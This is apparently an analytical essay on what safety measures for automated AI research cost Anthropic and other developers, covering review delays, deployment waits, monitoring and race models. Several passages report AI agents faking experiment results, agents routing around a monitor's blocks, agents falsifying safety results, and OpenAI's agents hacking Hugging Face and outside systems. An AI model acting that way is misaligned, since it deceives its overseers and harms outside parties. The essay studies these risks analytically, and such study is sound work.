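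### The day Anthropic's shares rose 16%

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model to improve safety and security. Its shares rose 15.86% to $106.45, their highest close since the company listed on November 19. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value. Some reports concluded that investors had welcomed the caution.

Anthropic's shares rose much more than the market. *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the changes in the main indexes, and *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) lists those for other companies.

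| Share or index | Change on November 30 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% |
| Cloudflare (internet security) | +11.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks (internet security) | +10.1% |
| Alphabet | +7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.5% |
| Nvidia | +1.4% |
| S&P 500 | +0.6% |

Economists estimate the effect of news by subtracting the return they would have expected without it:

abnormal return = R − βRₘ

R is the share's return, Rₘ is the Nasdaq's, and β is how many percent the share usually moves when the Nasdaq moves 1%. Anthropic's abnormal return was 14.4% if its β was 1, and 13.0% if its β was 2. Nobody could estimate β well, because this was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, but at either value the market explains little of the rise.

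Other news from the same day explains more. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which probably also explains why security companies' shares rose so sharply. Investors could have taken the discovery as evidence that Anthropic's models were more capable than expected. Some may have drawn the same conclusion from the delay, since a company has more reason to postpone training a model it expects to be very powerful.

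The shares were also recovering from a fall. They had dropped as low as $73.85 the week before, below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On Friday, the last trading day before the announcement, they gained 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Since the shares rose that much without a safety announcement, the 16% rise on the day of the announcement could plausibly have happened without it.

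The timing of the gain doesn't settle whether the announcement caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, when the announcement was already public. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later. Investors may have needed time to understand the announcement, or they may have been responding to something else.

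The shares could have risen even if investors disliked the delay. If the news about encryption added 10%, bargain hunters added 8% and the delay took off 2%, the shares would have risen by about 16%. It also seems unlikely that a delay of at least six weeks could be worth $190 billion, which is more than 11 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Researchers usually average over dozens of similar announcements so that unrelated news cancels out, but there has been only one announcement like this from a listed AI developer.

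Investors probably did not think the delay would seriously damage Anthropic, since its shares had their best day so far. They may have thought a six-week delay would do little harm, or expected competitors to slow down too.

Research on other companies suggests that investors pay attention to AI policy. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures how strongly each company's shares move with news about four kinds of AI risk, then tests whether the more exposed shares earn higher returns. Higher returns would mean that investors want compensation for bearing the risk. Only the category labeled misinformation was consistently linked to higher returns, in all 30 versions of the analysis. This category included news about executive orders, state laws and voluntary safety commitments, so investors may have been worrying about regulation as much as about false information. A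 developer that made strict regulation less likely might therefore be able to sell its shares at a higher price. The study does not test whether shareholders reward companies for being safer.

### Is safety talk just marketing?

Skeptics think Anthropic uses its warnings to sell its products. The State of AI, an industry publication, argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, and that doing so set it apart from other developers while it built the same technology faster. The warnings also attracted staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day it listed its shares.

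More than 100 people attended that protest, and a few days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. So some of Anthropic's harshest critics study AI risk closely, while consumers who have used Claude trust it more than its rivals. Zou's participants were probably judging their own experience with Claude. The critics object mainly to Anthropic's part in using AI to build more capable AI, which customers don't see when they ask Claude for help with a spreadsheet.

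One answer to the skeptics is that costly commitments reveal more than cheap ones. Let G be what a company gains from a better reputation, C the cost of the commitment and V the value that the company itself places on preventing harm. A company that cares only about profit makes the commitment if G is greater than C. One that also cares about safety makes it if G + V is greater than C. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when

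G < C < G + V

Suppose G is $70 million and a careful company values the prevented harm at $50 million. A blog post about the dangers of AI costs almost nothing, so both companies publish one and readers learn nothing about either. A commitment that costs $100 million is worthwhile only for the careful company.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms looks like the second kind. The company lost a government customer and risked losing many others, with no guaranteed reward. This is decent evidence that its leaders were willing to lose business to keep those two limits, but weaker evidence about how they will behave when keeping a limit would mean losing the lead to a competitor, which is the critics' concern.

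The State of AI considers the prospectus more credible than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because the company can be liable for what it tells investors. But it is mostly liable for saying too little, so it still has fairly little to lose by listing frightening risks. It would have had more to lose by promising investors that it would give up profits for safety. Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect investors to pay extra for such a promise.

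A large reward would also make commitments less informative. If G in the example rose to $120 million, the company that cares only about profit would make the $100 million commitment too. Third parties would still benefit if the measure worked, because it would protect them whatever the company's motive. But outsiders could no longer use the commitment to predict what either company would do once the reward disappeared.

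## What do measures that slow automated AI research cost?

Human checks do not yet slow automated AI research much, but they will slow it proportionally more as the research speeds up. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days and human review takes five. Review then slows a company that does research twice as fast as before by 9%, and one that does it 100 times as fast by 83%. Lost sales are a separate cost and could be larger. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run and paused the release of new frontier models, but it has not published what either decision cost.

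### How much of the research is automated?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to make this estimate, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on the research group Epoch AI's scale, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Nothing reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

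Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor figures like this one.

The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Research probably goes faster than that, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

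The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

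But the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though the companies it studies give it free access to their models.

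Anthropic's employees have reported larger gains. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, describes a March survey of 130 of its research staff. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Producing four times as much doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

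### Where the costs fall

A developer can slow automated research in several ways, and each has a different cost:

- Delayed training. The next model arrives later, but researchers can keep working with the current ones.
- A wait before internal use. A finished model is available, but the company doesn't yet use it to build its successor.
- Human approval. AI agents stop at certain points until a person has checked their work.
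- Monitoring. Other systems check what agents do, either before an action takes effect or afterwards.
- Restricted access. Only some employees or agents can use the strongest model, or the model can't reach some of the company's systems.
- Compute reserved for safety. Chips that run safety experiments aren't available for making models more capable.

Checks that run after the agents have finished cost money but hardly delay the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's retrospective monitoring flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further examination, and that people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Having people read all 100,000, at half an hour each, would take about 1,250 full-time reviewers. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost $375 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. However, reviewers would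 find some problems only after other agents had built on the faulty work.

Checks that run before an agent acts can interrupt the research. Anthropic's real-time monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. At that rate, the monitor would interrupt few agents. The more important unknowns are how many of those blocks were false positives and how long a blocked agent took to find another way to do its job.

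When Anthropic published how it had allocated its compute during one week in July, it cautioned that safety work usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute understates the effort that goes into it. A developer may therefore be able to fund a lot of safety research before it has to give up a large training run.

### A review step that doesn't get faster

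Let a research cycle, from an idea to a tested result, take one unit of time without AI. If AI makes the work *s* times as fast, the cycle takes 1/*s*. If people must then review the result, and this takes a fixed fraction *r* of the original cycle, the overall speedup is

1 / (1/*s* + *r*)

For example, a project that used to take 100 days and needs five days of review has an *r* of 0.05. AI that works ten times as fast cuts the research to ten days, and AI that works 100 times as fast cuts it to one day, but the review takes five days in both cases. The table is illustrative because nobody has published a measured value of *r*.

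| Speedup without review | Speedup with review | Speed lost to review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 33% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 83% |

However fast the AI becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 20. This is Amdahl's law, which Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses in discussing Anthropic's productivity figures. If half of a job isn't coding, and people can neither skip that half nor speed it up, even instant coding can only double output.

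METR estimates that models have been improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. At those speeds, the same review step would reduce a company's speed by 5% to 13%. The comparison is loose because METR measured how fast models improve, while the formula concerns how fast researchers complete projects. But it suggests why a company might accept thorough review today and resist it in two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

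A developer can reduce *r* much as Anthropic reduced the compute its jailbreak classifiers need, by checking everything lightly and only a small part closely. If one project in ten needs the five-day review, *r* falls to 0.005 on average, and a hundredfold speedup falls only to 67-fold. This depends on the light check correctly identifying the projects that need the full review.

AI can also do the reviewing, which then gets faster along with the research. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. The company calculated that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, all of which its engineers had missed. But a reviewer trained the same way as the agent it reviews may share the agent's faults, which matters more for deliberate deception than for ordinary bugs.

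### Slower work is not the same as slower progress

The table measures how fast researchers and agents get through their work. Progress in AI also depends on compute, so it should slow by less than the work does, though how much less is disputed. Anthropic argued in the spring that overall progress would double only once AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did then, which implies labor roughly 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that progress would double once labor was about five times as fast. It estimates that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, implies a figure of around eight times.

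As a simple illustration, suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of work, *s*^*a*. If a fivefold speedup doubles progress, *a* is 0.43. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold speedup, *a* is 0.19. The review step that cut the speed of work by a third, from 10 to 6.7, would then slow progress by 7% to 16%. At the higher level of automation, where review cut the speed of work by 83%, progress would slow by 29% to 54%.

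The dispute therefore also affects which precautions slow research most. If Anthropic is right, labor is plentiful compared with compute, and a company can make its agents wait for approval without losing much progress. Reserving compute for safety would slow research more, because compute is scarcer. If Redwood Research is right, requiring human approval loses about twice as much progress as Anthropic's figures imply.

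### What does a two-week wait cost?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

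During the wait, researchers continue to use the previous model. They lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If each model makes research *g* times as fast as the one before, a wait of *w* days costs

*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

days of research at the new speed. If *g* is 1.5, a 14-day wait costs 4.7 days. What share of the company's research this represents depends on how often new models arrive.

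| New model every | Research lost to a 14-day wait | Research lost to a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 11% |
| 3 months | 5% | 22% |
| 2 months | 8% | 33% |
| 1 month | 16% | 56% |

These percentages are also illustrative, and 1.5 may be too high for a minor update. But whatever the exact value, a wait that seems trivial when models arrive twice a year becomes a serious handicap when they arrive monthly. With a 60-day wait and monthly models, the company would always be two models behind.

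*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports predictions from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. In that model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement, would postpone these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The later milestone is postponed more because the wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. With the values in the table, it would take three generations of models to lose two weeks.

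A wait could also save research time. Suppose a new model habitually fakes results, and removing its work from the company's code and experiments would take 60 days. If two weeks of testing reliably caught such a model, losing 4.7 days to the wait would be worthwhile if at least one model in 13 had a fault this bad. A company that cared only about the speed of its own research might therefore adopt a short wait, although it would have less reason to accept a 60-day wait.

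The rule covers only work on more capable successors, so Anthropic could apparently use a new model for safety research immediately. That keeps the cost down and gives safety researchers a head start, but someone has to decide which projects count as safety research. RLHF would have been hard to classify, since it was alignment work that also made the models far more useful.

### What Anthropic announced in November

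In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described what Anthropic had done on its own. Besides the 14-day wait, it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

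Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

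The pause in releases was the opposite of Anthropic's choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with crude filters instead of waiting for better ones. Holding back a trained model is probably the most expensive item on this list, since the company has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the model.

Better security offset some of the cost of the training delay. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei did not say how serious these issues were. But Anthropic's main asset is a set of files that a thief could copy, so it had a strong commercial reason to fix them and would have had to do some of this work eventually.

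Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying pretraining without knowing when the company would otherwise have started. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case it would have given up little. Another reader replied that an employee would probably have exposed a false claim this public. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

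### Why six weeks might cost only three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research.

In the meantime, researchers can use the chips that the run would have occupied to look for better training methods. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. So a company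 could in principle stop pretraining and still make its models considerably more capable.

An invented example shows how 42 days can shrink to about three. It is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model.

1. Anthropic plans a 90-day training run but starts it 42 days late.
2. During those six weeks, researchers find methods that cut the compute the run needs by 20%. The run now takes 72 days, so it finishes only 24 days late.
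3. Existing models have also improved in the meantime. The new model makes research only 12% faster than they do.
4. The company therefore loses 24 × (1 − 1/1.12) days of research, or about 2.6.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than a longer, one-time delay to training because it applies to every new AI model. After a one-time delay, the company can catch up over the next few months.

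Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks is half of its lead in calendar time. If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay uses up only about 3% of that lead when measured by what the companies' models can do. Model capability is the better guide to who wins a research race, but calendar time may matter more for sales, because customers can't buy a model that is still in training.

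A delay that barely affects the company's research also barely affects how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. That would be a serious criticism if slowing capabilities had been the only purpose, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training the model. The two to three days don't measure whether it succeeded.

### The price of a late model

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best available evidence of what delay costs. The company warned investors that safety measures of this kind could slow its capability gains relative to rivals. It also disclosed that models less than six months old accounted for more than 80% of its $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is at least $13.4 billion, or about $146 million a day.

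If Anthropic lost every sale of recent models for six weeks, it would lose about $6.1 billion in revenue, which is a rough ceiling on the cost of a six-week delay to its next model. The actual loss would be much smaller, because current models would stay on sale. The 80% figure mostly reflects customers switching to the newest model when it appears, and many of them would have kept paying for the old one.

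A more realistic estimate starts from revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters. If new models caused all of this growth and every later model arrived six weeks late, revenue would run six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. At that rate of growth, it would be about 16% lower, a loss of $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third. If new models caused only 25% of the growth, the loss would be about 4%, or $0.7 billion.

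| Assumption about a six-week delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Customers keep using current models | Close to zero |
| New models cause a quarter of growth | $0.7 billion a quarter |
| New models cause all growth | $2.6 billion a quarter |
| No sales of recent models for six weeks | $6.1 billion in total |

The losses in the middle rows last until Anthropic catches up, and the invented training example suggests that it could make up much of the lost time quickly. These are losses of revenue, and profit would fall by less because Anthropic would need less compute to serve fewer customers. If Anthropic is short of compute, as it was when it launched Fable 5, it may not be able to serve the extra customers anyway.

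Competitors' actions could matter more than any of this. If OpenAI releases a much better coding model during the six weeks, some programmers will switch, and they may not return when Anthropic's model comes out. If competitors are delayed too, the loss could be close to zero. One of StanislavKrym's readers believed that safety problems had already forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount in the autumn. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay.

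Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The essay's account of the recent delays would be more useful with figures. Anthropic knows how many days each launch was delayed and what similar models earned in their first weeks, so it could estimate the cost of the release pause far better than outsiders can.

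### Limits on customers' AI research

Anthropic has also restricted AI research by its customers. When it released Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with developing frontier AI systems, and it didn't show users when the limits applied. After people protested, Anthropic made the limits visible.

Hiding a limit makes each false positive more harmful, although it also makes it harder for people to test ways around the limit. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may spend days on a bad experiment and then blame the method instead of the model. Customers outside AI research may also start to wonder whether their own disappointing answers were deliberate, so a hidden safeguard that affects very few requests can damage trust among many more customers than it restricts.

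Visible limits avoid most of this damage, but they still turn away some paying customers. The people most affected are those who build AI systems, who are also among the heaviest users of coding models. But some of them work for Anthropic's rivals. Stopping a rival from using Claude to develop a better model could earn Anthropic more than it loses in fees, at least until the rival finds another model nearly as good as Claude. Anthropic's precautions on its own research have no such commercial benefit, because they slow Anthropic but not its rivals.

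## Will developers adopt these measures if no customer pays for them?

Developers will probably monitor their research agents without outside pressure, because an agent that fakes results wastes its developer's money. They have much less reason to make agents wait for human approval or to leave a finished model unused for two months, and skipping these steps becomes more tempting as AI speeds up research. So far, very little requires them to do either. California and New York require safety plans that cover internal use, but these laws don't limit how fast a company may automate its research.

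### What each measure returns

The four returns from safety work change when a developer is its own customer. The developer gets better research rather than a better product to sell. Permission to sell matters only if a regulator, an auditor or a large buyer asks how the company uses its models internally. Avoided losses include stolen weights, corrupted code and wasted experiments, as well as lawsuits from outsiders. Safety work improves the company's reputation only if outsiders learn what the company does.

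The predictions in this table assume no new law and no agreement between competitors.

| Measure | Better research | Permission to sell | Avoided losses | Reputation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after agents act | High | Some | High | Low | All leading developers do it |
| Monitoring that blocks actions | Some | Some | High | Low | Most do it, with few interruptions |
| Restricted access | None | Low | High | Low | Common against theft, looser for research agents |
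| Human approval | Some | Low | Some | Low | Survives for large training runs, disappears from routine work |
| Compute reserved for safety | Some | Low | Some | Some | Grows more slowly than other research compute |
| A wait before internal use | Low | None | Some | Some | Two weeks at a few companies, not 60 days |
| Delayed training | None | None | Low | Some | Rare and short |

These are judgments, but events could prove them wrong. If several leading developers each held new models back for 60 days without a law or agreement requiring it, the prediction about waiting would be badly wrong.

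### Why developers might pay for safety themselves

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute for experiments that agents run, and the agents fake 4% of the results. If each faked result leads researchers to waste as much on follow-up work as the experiment itself cost, faking costs the developer $80 million a year. A monitor that prevents half of this waste and adds 1% to the compute bill would save $40 million a year and cost $10 million.

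If agents faked 1% of results, the same monitor would just break even. OpenAI's best model cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's public test runs, so the commercial case for monitoring may weaken as agents become more honest. A developer that cares only about wasted compute could reasonably stop monitoring at that point, although the rarest faults may be the most dangerous.

Engineering can also make safeguards cheaper to run, as it did for Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. Monitoring of research agents could become cheaper in the same way. Engineering can't shorten a 14-day wait, though faster testing might let a company choose a shorter one.

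A serious internal accident would be expensive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a training cluster costs $5 million a day, a two-week pause wastes up to $70 million, not counting the delay to the next model. A company that expected one such pause a year would have good reason to spend $20 million on containment that halved the risk, but OpenAI learned what a pause would cost only after the accident.

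### Why they might not

A company that sells an unsafe product risks losing its customers if they find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this risk in a simple model. Developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a developer that ignores safety gets nothing if outsiders discover it. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed, its share against one careful competitor rises from a half to two-thirds. Ignoring safety is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

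Customers can't inspect a developer's internal research, so the chance of discovery there is probably much lower. Employees may leak information, and an accident may become public, as one did when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, customers might never have heard about it.

The commercial case also covers only faults that hurt the developer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that misaligned agents could falsify the results of safety experiments. A faked capability result wastes money, and someone will probably notice when the new model performs badly, but a faked safety result that looks reassuring may help the company launch sooner. Because this loses no sales, a monitor designed to protect research productivity might not look for it.

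Executives may also ignore warnings about losses that haven't happened yet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the prospect of an expensive accident was not enough to change the company's behavior, at least before one happened.

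Waiting and approval also don't improve any product, and they slow work down proportionally more as automation increases. A company could therefore sincerely adopt a review step in 2026 and drop it in 2028 without changing its mind about the risks.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be if each badly wanted to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing.

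Take two teams for whom losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5.

1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 becomes about 0.01 more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.5 on average, so the team gains 0.005.
2. The team would have won half the time anyway. In those cases it is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005.
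3. The gain equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to change.

Both teams stay at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. More generally, the teams settle on

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest capability a team could have. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

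The researchers also worked out what happens when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams and a *μ* of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

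Most AI companies are not in a race this extreme. They release new models every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next, so *e* should be well below 1. It would be much higher if executives believed that the first company to automate its research fully would stay ahead permanently. How willing they are to wait may therefore depend as much on this belief as on what the wait costs.

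### When profit is enough to slow companies down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-maximizing companies that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Each company can advance at full speed or only as fast as safety research.

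In the simplest version, the annual risk is the same however far ahead the leader is. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both companies then do better by pacing than by racing if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *λ* is the annual rate of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and *α* − *β* is how fast each company's profits grow when both race. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Pacing costs five percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile for both companies if racing carries more than about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

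But the companies may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A company can't do much to reduce the risk alone, because the risk depends on whichever company is ahead. If one pauses and an equally capable rival doesn't, the first loses profits and the risk stays the same.

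*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern in a different game. Two developers must each be either always safe or always unsafe. If being unsafe has less than a 51.5% chance of ruining the developer that chooses it, both choose to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, both choose safety. Between these values, each does best by copying the other. The thresholds depend on the payoffs in the experiment, but a developer would have to expect very large losses before it gave up a big competitive advantage on its own.

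Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide their internal models. A longer gap between building a model and releasing it lets a company gain a larger lead before its rival can react. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals increased the danger. But the teams in their analysis can't respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can stop cooperating if a rival speeds up. AI developers make new decisions every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide. However, the version in which companies can hide AI models assumes that those models pose no risk until release, which the attack on Hugging Face showed to be false.

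Close competition makes developers less likely to adopt safety measures that no customer pays for. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a model in which companies divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, evenly matched companies tend to spend less on safety than a company with an overwhelming lead. Safety can be especially low when one company is slightly ahead, because the other may sacrifice safety to catch up. The leading American developers are close to this worst case because the gaps between them are small.

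### How much safety work will be necessary?

The alignment tax, meaning the share of its resources that a developer must devote to safety, may change as AI automates the research. The share needed for safety to keep up rises if AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and falls if it speeds up safety work more.

Suppose that a company stays safe as long as it does at least *k* units of safety research for every unit of capability research. If AI multiplies the productivity of capability research by *C* and that of safety research by *S*, the share of resources that must go to safety is

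*kC* / (*kC* + *S*)

With *k* = 0.25 and no automation, the share is 20%.

| Capability research | Safety research | Share needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20% |
| 10 times as productive | 10 times as productive | 20% |
| 10 times as productive | Twice as productive | 56% |
| Twice as productive | 10 times as productive | 5% |

Automation will probably speed up capability research before safety research. Capability results are easier to measure, for example by checking whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, and developers have a stronger commercial reason to automate this work. Safety research more often depends on judging whether an argument is right. But it tends to need less compute, so a large supply of AI labor could help safety research more than capability research.

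The necessary share may rise and then fall. Systems about as capable as people can do only limited damage, and by the time AI is far more capable, researchers may understand much better how to make it safe. The share would then be highest in between, when AI is moderately better than people and developers are still learning how to control it. This is also when a developer would lose the most research for each day it waits.

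Anthropic's 14-day wait could reduce the imbalance slightly, because it appears to apply only to capability research and so would give safety researchers a head start. That head start would be more useful if new models arrived monthly rather than twice a year.

### What a limited safety budget buys

Even a developer that wants to be safe will accept only a limited loss of speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this limit as a budget. A developer that uses the budget efficiently chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost.

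Suppose a developer will accept a 10% loss of research speed, and has these options:

| Measure | Speed lost | Original risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1% | 20% |
| 14-day wait | 5% | 15% |
| Human approval | 10% | 25% |

The best choice is monitoring and the wait, which together cost 6% and remove 35% of the risk. If better tools halved the cost of human approval, the developer could instead combine approval with monitoring and remove 45% of the risk for the same 6%.

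Redwood Research describes two situations in which the budget model works. In one, the developer shares the researchers' concerns but is rushing because a less careful competitor is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make some concessions, for example because valuable employees might quit. Employees who understand the research can then ask for the measures that reduce risk most for a given burden on the developer.

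The budget model fails when the pressure comes from people with different priorities. If a regulator or the public demands human approval because it sounds reassuring, the developer in the example might spend its whole 10% on that and remove only 25% of the risk. Outsiders also favor measures they can verify. An auditor can easily confirm that a person approved an experiment, but not that the person understood it, so a developer trying to satisfy the auditor has little reason to make sure they did.

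### Safety work that would have happened anyway

Some people in AI safety argue that extra effort on commercially useful safety work adds very little. A company will keep paying for such work until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of losses. If a charity pays for $5 million of the same work, the company can spend $5 million less, and the total stays the same. On this view, donors should fund work that no company would pay for, such as research on verifying international agreements. Christiano similarly argued that somebody was likely to develop RLHF because it was commercially valuable.

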